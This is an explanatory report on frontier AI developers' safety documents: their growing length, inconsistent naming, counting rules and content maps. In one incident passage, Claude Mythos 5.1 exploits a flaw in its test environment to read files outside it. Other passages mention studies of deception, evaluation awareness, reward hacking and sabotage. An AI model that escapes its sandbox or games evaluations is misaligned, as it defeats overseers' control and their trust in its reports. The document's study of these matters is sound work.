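# The length and inconsistency of frontier AI developers' safety documents

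## Which safety documents frontier AI developers publish

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. When one of them releases a model, it usually also publishes documents about the model's risks, covering what the model can do, how the developer tested it, which safeguards it added and why it judged the release acceptable. Developers began doing this voluntarily, borrowing the practice from academic machine learning. Since 2025, the European Union and California have required parts of it by law.

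The documents have grown longer. In 2019 researchers intended a short summary to accompany each model, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Developers also use different names for similar documents, so anyone comparing two companies first has to work out which documents correspond.

### Model cards and system cards

A model card summarizes one model's uses, test results and limits. In *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, Samadi (2026) traces the form to a 2019 proposal by Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors. They wanted whoever trained a model to state who should use it, for what purpose, and how its performance varied across populations and tasks.

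A model card describes one model, but a product such as Instagram's feed combines many models with ranking rules, policy decisions and an interface. Meta found that a card for one model left out most of this, so in 2022 it published a prototype "system card" for the feed. OpenAI's GPT-4 System Card of March 2023 used the same name but focused mainly on risks: false statements, harmful content, cybersecurity, and whether the model could act on its own. More than fifty outside experts took part in the testing, and OpenAI warned that its examples were selective and many of its evaluations incomplete.

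A system card is, roughly, a long report that a developer writes on a model's tests, risks and safeguards and publishes with the model's release. Outside testers often contribute, and anyone may read it. Customers look in it for limits on use, safety researchers for methods, and journalists for material to cite. Samadi points out that the company under scrutiny controls the document, so a card can support an audit but can't replace one.

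Developers have never fully distinguished "model cards" from "system cards". Google DeepMind often uses "model card" for documents that contain adversarial testing and risk classifications, which other companies would call system cards. Anthropic has also mixed the terms. In the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an entry from 6 February corrects "model card" to "system card" on one page, but an entry from 10 February refers to "the Opus 4.5 model card".

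### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. The framework exists before any particular release, and the developer applies it in the system card. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, according to TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026), a personal blog post highly critical of the company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish such frameworks. Anthropic still lists the pledge among its voluntary commitments. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had a framework, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues'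 *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

Frameworks are public, and companies revise them often. The five that Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares are all dated between April and September 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced its own. Version 3.0 of the RSP, published in February 2026, dropped the original promise to pause development if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals instead, and archives the goals it has met or changed in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). A reader assessing a release therefore needs the version in force on the release date, which may not be the one now on the website.

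### Risk reports

A system card covers one release, while a risk report periodically assesses the overall risk from a developer's models. According to Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card, each system card discusses how the new model changes the assessment in the latest risk report, and the risk report covers all the company's models and examines the threats and safeguards in depth. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes the situation as of 15 July. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) gives the interval between reports as three to six months.

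The form grew out of narrower documents. Anthropic (2025) wrote a pilot report on sabotage by its models, based mainly on evidence from Claude Opus 4. It then committed to writing a sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. Because it was hard to judge whether a model had crossed the relevant capability threshold, the company would write the report that the threshold called for without settling the question. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced the sabotage report in the system card but published it after launch, so the card available on release day neither contained the report nor linked to it.

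In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it removes passages from the public version if they would increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. It gives the removed passages to an internal review team. Outside reviewers may also see more than the public does. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drew on a version of Anthropic's February 2026 report that includes five passages missing from the public version.

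### Documents that the law requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, adds practical detail. Signing is voluntary, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a company that adheres to the Code complies with the Act.

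Signatories write a safety framework and, for each model, a Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report). They send the Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to justify their conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable. It contains much of the same information as a system card but is written for the AI Office. Signatories have to publish only summaries, and only in limited cases. CSET regards this as a serious gap in public scrutiny.

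California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies more on publication. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, large developers must publish a framework, and all frontier developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new frontier model. The report gives the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarises the assessments of catastrophic risk and describes the role of outside evaluators. A good system card already contains most of this information.

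To comply with SB 53, Anthropic created a second framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), which it announced in a December 2025 post and also uses for the EU Code. It keeps the RSP as its voluntary policy, and its system cards refer to both frameworks.

The last kind of document is the incident notice, which reports that a model or its developer was involved in a safety or security failure. Some notices are public. Others go to an authority, such as the reports of critical safety incidents that developers make to California's Office of Emergency Services under SB 53. Incidents are also reported in other documents, such as the Fable 5.1 card, in which Anthropic describes how Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its closed test environment during an outside test to read files beyond that environment. A notice can also change how readers interpret documents already published. Axios' *Anthropic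 sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

### The documents behind one release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The table lists the public documents a reader needs to follow its main safety claims.

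| Document | Date | Why a reader needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch post | 22 September 2026 | Headline claims; names of outside testers |
| System card, Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Test results, safeguards, the judgement on release |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.0 from February 2026, amended since | Definitions of the capability thresholds |
| Frontier Compliance Framework | From December 2025 | The corresponding tiers for legal purposes |
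| Risk Report | August 2026 | The argument behind the "low" misalignment rating |
| System card, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | The model against which Anthropic judges Opus 5.5 |
| System card, Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | The model that handles most cybersecurity requests |
| METR's summary | 22 September 2026 | Terms and limits of the outside test |

The documents depend on one another. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, meaning that it could significantly help people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons. The card judges that the model lacks "CB-2" capabilities, which would let it replace the rare experts needed to make new ones. Its summary explains that Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.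 The earlier card for Mythos 5.1 lists those weaknesses as weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration and mistakes that only an expert would catch. The Opus 5.5 card also relies on the August Risk Report for its misalignment rating.

The table includes Opus 4.8 because Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to that older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Someone who wants to know how an ordinary customer's cybersecurity request will be handled therefore also needs the test results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8.

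The launch post is a poor substitute for a developer's other safety documents. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model did better on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour than any model the company had tested before. The system card also reports that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared when it was tested as an agent without its production safeguards. Both statements can be true because they concern different tests.

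Anthropic writes in the card that outside testing produced findings consistent with its own conclusion on automated AI research. METR (2026) describes its testing as a preliminary evaluation under an unpaid agreement, with ten business days of access and five tasks. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the result. METR also says it did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Its findings therefore support the threshold decision less than a quick reading of the card would suggest.

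Anthropic said in 2025 that it intended to sign the Code, so it may also have written a Model Report, though the public would probably not see it.

### What "volume" can mean

Complaints about the volume of these documents conflate three quantities, one of which is the length of a single document. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews major releases as thezvi, complained about "another 244 page system card". His earlier review, *Claude Opus 4.5*, compared Anthropic's 150 pages with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro. He did not consider brevity a virtue, and complained that Google had run tests and withheld the results, as Anthropic had in several places. In *GPT 5.5*, he called OpenAI's shorter card for that model "stingy".

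A developer can publish more documents per release while making each one shorter. If it moves its general argument about risk from the system card to a separate risk report, the card gets shorter but there is one more document to read. Documents also overlap, so a tally can count the same text twice. For example, METR's summary of its Opus 5.5 evaluation appears both on METR's website and in Anthropic's system card.

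Anthropic issued at least five system cards in under four months of 2026, covering Opus 4.8 (28 May), Sonnet 5 (30 June), Opus 5 (24 July), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September), and Opus 5.5 (22 September). Frequent releases add pages and make documents go out of date sooner. The July card assessed Opus 5 by comparison with Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated as posing "very low" alignment risk. Three weeks later, the August Risk Report raised the company's overall estimate to "low".

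### What "inconsistent" can mean

Safety documents can put the same information in different places. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic covers cybersecurity outside the chapter on its scaling policy, and splits alignment between a short risk judgement in chapter 2 and the behavioural evidence in chapter 6. OpenAI has put some of its material on a website that it can update, where readers can't use page numbers to locate a passage. Readers can still find the information despite these differences, but it takes longer.

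Differences in terminology cause more trouble because a reader may not notice them. Developers use different names for the same kind of document: Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, Meta a Frontier AI Framework and xAI a Risk Management Framework. One label can also cover several things. Anthropic uses "threat model 1" in the Fable 5.1 card both for known chemical and biological weapons and, under the heading of autonomy, for misaligned AI systems. It also changed the title of the autonomy version from "Sabotage" in its February *Risk Report* (2026) to "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August. SiliconANGLE reported that Threat Model 1 in the August report concerned catastrophic harms such as help with biological weapons, and that Threat Model 2 concerned "smaller hazards". This description fits neither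 pair of threat models in the September card.

Test conditions are the model version, tools, prompts, effort and scoring rules under which a developer obtained a result. Two figures for the same test may not be comparable if these differ. Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about virology that include images, and reported scores from both versions in the Fable 5.1 card:

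| Model | Old version | Updated version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Mythos 5.1 | not given | 0.58 |

On the updated version, Mythos 5.1 scores above Opus 5 and below Mythos 5. A reader who compared its score of 0.58 with the old figures would wrongly conclude that it scores below Opus 5 and above Mythos 5. Anthropic does not regard the gaps as meaningful, and all the scores are far above the expert average of 0.221, so the gaps did not affect the release. The same mistake would matter if a score were close to a threshold.

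It can even be hard to tell which version of a model was tested. Anthropic says in the same card's summary of risk findings that it ran all the evaluations "in this section" on the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it says that several biology scores come from an earlier version without the usual safeguards, because the safeguarded model tended to refuse the questions. Whether the two statements conflict depends on how much of the card "this section" covers. For other developers' models, Anthropic mostly uses the figures those developers published, so the reader has to look up the test conditions in their documents.

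## Counting the documents and measuring their length

Anthropic's system cards grew from about 120 pages in May 2025 to 317 in June 2026, then shrank to 212 by September 2026. In mid-2025, its main competitors' cards were about 30 pages or fewer, and xAI had none for its newest model. These figures depend on what is counted, so it helps to set the counting rules first.

### Rules for the count

Six decisions cover most cases:

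1. List the developers and the period. Keep developers that published nothing on the list and enter a zero for them, or the average will be too high.
2. Choose pages, words or tokens. Anyone can check a page count against the document, but words allow a fairer comparison between developers with different layouts. Tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes, matter mainly to someone who wants a model to read the documents.
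3. Decide whether contents pages, changelogs and appendices count.
4. Decide whether web pages and linked reports count.
5. Save a dated copy of every document.
6. Record how many models each document covers.

Published page counts can differ even for a single document. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, gave the length of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 as 120 pages. The Future of Life Institute gave it as 122 in its mid-2025 comparison of seven developers. The institute also placed the card's alignment assessment on pages 19–48 in one entry and pages 22–51 in another. Such a shift can arise when one person uses the printed page numbers and another uses the PDF viewer's, or when the developer adds pages in a revision. The institute gives the assessment's length as 30 pages in one place and 29 in another. Pages 22 to 51 make 30 pages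 if both ends count, while subtracting 22 from 51 gives 29.

Front matter and appendices make a bigger difference to the page count. In Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the title page, changelog, summary and contents take up 11 pages and the appendix another 11, which leaves 295 of the 317. Most of that appendix reports interviews with the model, which some readers will want. Few will want the four-page appendix of Anthropic's Opus 5 card, which consists of web addresses that the company blocked during tests and notes on test software. Word counts may also be too high, because software that extracts text from a PDF may pick up the bookmarks, which repeat the table of contents. The Fable 5 card's table of contents is seven pages long.

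Counting linked reports can greatly change a comparison of length. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had 17 pages in mid-2025, so Anthropic's 122-page card was about seven times as long. But Google also linked to a 45-page paper with further results, and Anthropic published a separate 25-page report on its safeguards. Including these brings Google's total to 62 pages and Anthropic's to 147, which is only 2.4 times as long.

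Web pages have no fixed length. The Future of Life Institute measured Meta's Llama 4 card at 14.5 pages by printing it from a browser, but another browser or font size would give a different figure. Developers can also change web pages without announcing it. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms and policies, detected a change to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card on 2 September 2026 (*Change record*, 2026). OpenAI had removed two links to older blog posts and added one to a new post, but had not changed the safety content. A word count taken before the change would therefore differ slightly from one taken after it.

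Other revisions change the substance of a card. On 25 June 2026, sixteen days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected the alignment risk in the executive summary from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the card. Two weeks earlier, the company had rewritten its description of one set of safeguards because it had changed the safeguards. In November 2025, it added a section on a test called WebArena to the published card for Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 card had no changelog when it first came out, but a copy from a few weeks later opens with one. Readers can use a changelog to learn what changed, but they need a saved copy of the earlier version to see the old text in full.

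Some cards cover more than one model, which affects the number of pages per model. The Claude 4 card covers two models and averages about 61 pages per model. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini also covers two, in 31.5 pages, or about 16 per model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and differ only in their safeguards, so it makes more sense to count them as one model.

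Anyone counting documents from a list of models also has to treat gaps in the list consistently. Ask Sage's *Canonical Provider Documentation*, a directory of developers' documents, lists no formal card for xAI's Grok 4.20 and links to the Grok 4.1 card as the closest substitute. For three of Google's image models, it links only to a page for programmers. Counting the substitute makes xAI's documentation look more regular than entering a zero for Grok 4.20 would.

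### Page counts by developer

The lengths below for the Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 cards are each document's last page number. The others come from readers' counts. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), a short blog post, gives 212 pages for Opus 4.6. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) gives 244 for Claude Mythos Preview, and allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* gives 232 for Opus 4.7. The figure of 244 pages for Opus 4.8 comes from thezvi, who complained about the length. The figures for other developers in 2025 come from the Future of Life Institute.

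| Developer | Document | Date | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 120 or 122 pages |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 147 pages |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 pages |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 212 pages |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 244 pages |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 232 pages |
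| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 244 pages |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 317 pages |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 194 pages |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 212 pages |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 31.5 pages |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 28,000 words |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | by mid-2025 | 17 pages |
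| Meta | Llama 4 | by mid-2025 | 14.5 pages |
| DeepSeek | R1 technical report | by mid-2025 | 22 pages |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4 technical report | by mid-2025 | 12.5 pages |
| xAI | Grok 3 | by mid-2025 | no card |

Anthropic's system cards were already getting longer before the first one in the table. *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), an exercise for software testers by Workroom Productions, puts the testing part of the June 2024 Claude 3.5 card at six pages. Willison described the Claude 4 card as nearly three times as long as the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, which implies that the 3.7 card was a little over 40 pages.

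From May 2025 to June 2026, the length rose by a factor of about 2.6. The Fable 5.1 card is a third shorter than the Fable 5 card and exactly as long as the Opus 4.6 card from February, although continuing the earlier trend would have meant well over 317 pages by September. Anthropic sometimes omits the most laborious tests, such as trials with human participants, for models that do not advance the capability frontier, which may partly explain the length of the Opus 5 card. This can't explain the length of the Fable 5.1 card, because Anthropic presents that model as its most capable.

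OpenAI's two entries use different units, so they do not yield a growth rate, but other evidence suggests that its cards have lengthened. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) found that the card for Astra, OpenAI's newest model in their collection, was also its longest. The 2025 figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are a starting point and show no trend. Campsie and colleagues describe xAI's Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, as the first Grok model with extensive documentation, though xAI had already published cards for Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1.

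### The 476,000-word collection

Campsie and colleagues, who write for the newsletter Free Systems, wanted to condense the evidence behind each release onto something like a trading card. They collected roughly 476,000 words in 22 model and system cards, along with release pages and evaluation reports. They found that Anthropic's documents were the longest on average.

They also report that the system cards in the collection average about 30,700 words. But a total of 476,000 words across 22 documents gives an average of about 21,600. The most likely explanation is that the higher average covers only the documents called system cards and leaves out the shorter model cards.

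There can be at most 15 system cards, because 16 averaging 30,700 words would total 491,000, more than the whole collection. With 15, the other seven documents would average only about 2,200 words, which seems too short given that Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro ran to 17 pages. With 14 system cards, the other eight documents would average about 5,800 words, and with 12, the other ten would average about 10,800. A count of 12 to 14 is therefore more plausible.

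These documents would mostly come from two companies. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, the article's companion website, lists 28 models, nine from OpenAI and seven from Anthropic. Those 16 models correspond to 15 documents because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share a card. The website's list is longer than the article's collection, so the match is only approximate. Still, the 30,700 figure is best read as the average for the longest kind of document, and 21,600 is the better figure for the collection as a whole.

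The website lists the Astra card at 28,000 words. This is OpenAI's longest system card, but it is still shorter than the average system card, so other developers' cards, most likely Anthropic's, must raise the average.

All of these documents are much longer than ordinary model cards. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosts more than 1.2 million cards. Their median length is 235 words, according to midah's *word_count_stats.json*, a data file published there. The Astra card is about 120 times as long as that median. About 45,000 of the Hugging Face cards, fewer than 4%, exceed 1,000 words. The longest is listed at exactly 5,000 words, which suggests that the count stopped there, so the true maximum may be higher.

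### Where the added pages went

Readers can trace the growth by subject in Anthropic's tables of contents. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card, the alignment assessment took up 65 of 147 pages, or 44%. It examined whether the model behaves as its developer intends, for example whether it deceives users or acts differently when a prompt looks like a test. The assessment's section on the model's internal computations was 26 pages long, longer than any of the card's other chapters.

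The table compares that card with three later ones. The Sonnet 4.5 card had short, separate chapters on honesty and reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating on the task). Anthropic later moved these subjects mostly into the alignment chapter, so the table counts those chapters as part of alignment for Sonnet 4.5.

| Subject | Sonnet 4.5 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
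| Alignment, honesty, reward hacking | 74 | 119 | 41 | 49 |
| Capabilities | 0 | 56 | 43 | 40 |
| Tests under the scaling policy | 25 | 42 | 23 | 31 |
| Model welfare | 9 | 34 | 29 | 27 |
| Safeguards and harmful requests | 9 | 18 | 17 | 18 |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| Safety of agents | 7 | 11 | 10 | 13 |
| Introduction, contents, appendices | 9 | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 147 | 317 | 194 | 212 |

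The total rose by 170 pages between Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5. The largest addition was the capabilities chapter, with 56 pages of results on coding, mathematics, finance and similar tasks. These results help customers choose a model and have some bearing on risk, but someone reviewing the safety case can skip most of them. Alignment added 45 pages, and model welfare, which concerns whether the model might have interests, added 25. The cybersecurity chapter lost two pages, although Anthropic considered Mythos 5 its most capable model in that field.

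The later decline came mainly from the alignment chapter. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card is 105 pages shorter than the Fable 5 card, and 70 of those pages were cut from that chapter. The Fable 5 card had a 14-page section on whether the model recognises that it is being evaluated and an 11-page section on whether it reasons about how its work will be graded. In the Fable 5.1 card, the grading section is three pages long, and evaluation awareness has no section of its own.

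Some of the cuts look like tidying. The June card has five examples of how Mythos 5 falls short of human researchers, spread over six pages, and the September card covers the same subject in one page. Other cuts may have removed evidence from outside testing. Four headings in the June card name the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compared with two in the July card for Opus 5 and none in the September card. Some of the institute's work could still appear under a more general heading, but a reviewer who relies on independent tests should check this before welcoming the shorter document.

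### Counting frameworks and their revisions

At least 12 companies had safety frameworks in November 2025. Anyone reproducing that count has to search under several names, since Bengio and colleagues note that companies also call these documents "Frontier AI Frameworks" or "Safety and Security Frameworks". Counting frameworks instead of companies gives a higher number, because Anthropic has two.

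The number of revisions differs more between companies than the number of frameworks. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, a proposed method for checking developers' claims, lists the versions that its author had verified by mid-2026:

| Developer | Framework | Version | Date of version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2 | 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 |
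| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 |

OpenAI and Anthropic both published their first frameworks in late 2023. OpenAI released version 2 in April 2025 and still listed that version more than a year later. Anthropic released version 3.0 in February 2026 and version 3.3 three months later. If it numbered its versions consecutively, it has published at least six. Each minor version may change only a few sentences, but a reader has to compare the texts to find out whether those sentences define a capability threshold. Anthropic also updated its February 2026 Risk Report on the day it released version 3.3, so anyone who had already read both documents had to check both again.

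### Estimating a year's volume

Anthropic published at least nine system cards in the first nine months of 2026. Seven of them are in the table of page counts above and total 1,655 pages, an average of 236 each. The other two are the cards for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5. At the same pace and average length, a full year's cards would total about 2,800 pages. If future cards are closer in length to the two newest in the table, the total would be about 2,400.

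The Free Systems website lists five OpenAI models for the same nine months. If none of their cards was longer than Astra's, they total at most 140,000 words, or about 187,000 words a year. The true figure could be higher because the list may be incomplete, as it omits at least two of Anthropic's 2026 cards (Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview).

Neither estimate includes risk reports, frameworks or incident notices. Both also overstate the amount of new text. Anthropic's descriptions of its training data, its contract workers and its legal compliance are almost the same in the Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 cards. When thezvi reviewed the Opus 4.8 card, six weeks after the release of Opus 4.7, he concentrated on what had changed. How long a reader needs therefore depends heavily on how much of the earlier cards they already know.

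### Whether longer documents disclose more

Stanford's AI Index 2026 concludes that frontier laboratories disclose less than they used to. Their cards can still run to 200 or 300 pages because a page count includes everything a developer chose to write, whether or not it answers the questions that others chose for measuring disclosure.

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores the company on a fixed series of questions. One is what the program that collects the company's web data is called and how website owners can opt out. Anthropic scored one point, supported by a short passage from the Claude 4 system card. The card's other hundred-odd pages don't affect that score. Another question is what the company's five largest data sources are by volume, and pages on alignment would not answer it, however many there were.

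Anthropic described its training data less specifically in the Fable 5 card than in the Claude 4 card, although the later card is more than two and a half times as long. In the Claude 4 card, the company listed public information from the internet up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data it generated itself. The corresponding sentence in the Fable 5 card lists public information from the internet, "public and private datasets", and synthetic data from other models, with no mention of users or a cutoff date. The Claude 4 card also had a note on the company's carbon footprint, which Willison criticised for its lack of numbers. The Fable 5 card's table of contents has no entry on the subject.

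Comparing developers leads to the same caution. The Future of Life Institute counted how many pages in each document dealt with general safety tests and how many with frontier risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks:

| Developer | Total pages | General safety tests | Frontier risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 122 | 10.5 | 36 |
| OpenAI | 31.5 | 7 | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 22 | none | none |
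| Google DeepMind | 17 | 2 | 8 |
| Meta | 14.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Zhipu AI | 12.5 | 1 | none |

DeepSeek's report is longer than Google's card but contains no safety tests. OpenAI gave about half its pages to frontier risks and Anthropic gave 30%, but Anthropic still had more than twice as many pages on them, not counting its 30-page alignment assessment. Even on a single subject, page count is a poor guide to quality. On cyberattacks, the institute rated three pages from Google as highly detailed and eight pages from OpenAI as moderately detailed. Material outside the card helped Google's rating, since Google had published its test suite openly and described its methods in separate papers.

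Longer cards have sometimes filled gaps. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records no internal or outside evaluation of chemical risk for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose card is 147 pages long. The Fable 5 card includes about one page of chemical results, which is more useful to a reviewer looking for that missing subject than the 56 pages on capabilities.

Developers also leave out some results on purpose, whatever the length of the card. Anthropic wrote in the Claude 4 card that a US government agency had helped evaluate its models for nuclear and radiological risks, and that the company does not publish the results. There is an obvious security reason for withholding them.

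A reader who wants to measure disclosure should therefore write a list of questions first, then record whether each card answers each question and whether anyone outside the company could check the answer. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, has a similar purpose. It compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are without testing the models themselves.

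## Finding the same information in differently arranged documents

A content map helps a reviewer find information that developers put under different headings or in different documents. It is a table with a row for each of the reviewer's questions and a column for each developer. Each cell lists the document and section containing the answer, or shows that no document answers the question.

### Building a content map

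As with measuring disclosure, the reviewer starts by writing the questions, because someone who starts from one developer's table of contents will tend to ask only about the subjects that developer chose to cover.

Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, provides a good starting list. Samadi compared eight documents: OpenAI's cards for GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's cards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, Google DeepMind's model card and framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, and Meta's report on Muse Spark. The aim was to see whether an outsider could follow the reasoning from a test result to the decision to release the model. To do that, a reader needs to know:

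- which version of the model the developer tested
- what each test measured, and how
- which capability threshold or other rule made the result matter
- which safeguards the developer added
- what risk remained
- who approved the release, and under which framework
- what the developer will do if later evidence changes the assessment

Most reviewers will also want to know who ran each test. The next step is to list every release document with its date and search each one for the answers. References should give section numbers, which also work for web pages.

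Empty cells need labels because a blank could mean that the reviewer hasn't looked yet, that the developer says it is withholding the answer, or that the reviewer searched every release document and found nothing. The reviewer can record an answer as missing only in the last case.

The table shows part of a map for two September 2026 releases, based on Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

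| Question | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which version was tested? | Card 1.4, with exceptions in 2.2.1 | Card, test by test (for example 4.1, 5.2, 8.2) |
| Which severe risks? | Card 2 and 3 | Card 1, with definitions in the Preparedness Framework |
| Which outside testers? | Card 1.5, then 2.2, 2.3.6, 3.5.2 and 5.2.1 | Card 5.2 for prompt injection |
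| Which safeguards? | Card 2.1.2 and 3.2; August Risk Report | Card 1 and 3 |
| What risk remains? | Card 2.1.2 and 2.4.2; August Risk Report | Card 1, especially point 5 on monitoring |
| Who approved the release? | No heading in the card; check the scaling policy and compliance framework | Not named in card 1; check the Preparedness Framework |

Anthropic answers the first question in section 1.4, where it states that results come from the final version unless it specifies otherwise. OpenAI instead describes the conditions for each test. It ran its tests of difficult prompts without the extra safeguards that surround the model in its products, and its tests for users under 18 with the age protections switched on. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, attacked a version with safeguards enabled. A reviewer therefore needs a separate reference for each important test of Astra.

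### How five developers arrange their documents

Anthropic and Meta each put most of their evidence in one long document. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card covers seven areas, from the scaling policy to capabilities, but the detailed account of safeguards is in the August Risk Report, and the Frontier Compliance Framework explains how Anthropic consults outside experts. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has passed a threshold when the necessary safeguards are already in place, so a short answer in the card doesn't always mean that work is missing.

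Definitions should come from the policy itself. According to thezvi, Anthropic narrowed its definition of the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and described the change as a revision in version 3.3 of its policy but as a clarification in the Opus 4.8 card. Anthropic (2026) publishes a short summary of each model on its Transparency Hub, with a link to the system card. The page is headed "Model Report", which a reader could easily confuse with the Model Report that developers send to the AI Office.

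Meta organised its *Safety & Preparedness Report* on Muse Spark around its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. As Samadi describes it, Meta first assesses the risk without safeguards, including chemical and biological capabilities that probably reached its high-risk category. It then assesses the risk that remains with safeguards, and judges this acceptable for use in Meta AI, the company's own assistant. This makes it easy to separate the model's capabilities from the product's risk. The conclusion about Meta AI doesn't automatically extend to other uses of the model.

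OpenAI puts its test results in the card and defines its risk levels in the separate Preparedness Framework. The Astra card still follows this arrangement, so a reader who learns in section 1 that the model reached the Critical level of cybersecurity capability needs the framework for the full definition of that level. OpenAI also published the card's overview as a separate post, *Safety overview* (2026), so a reviewer who has read either version can skip the other.

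On 22 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so someone looking for safety information on GPT-6 Sol has to look in the card for Astra. OpenAI also updated some of its alignment tests that day and put Astra's new results in the same appendix, so a map that cites only the alignment chapter would omit them. A week later, OpenAI added another appendix on "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on Astra.

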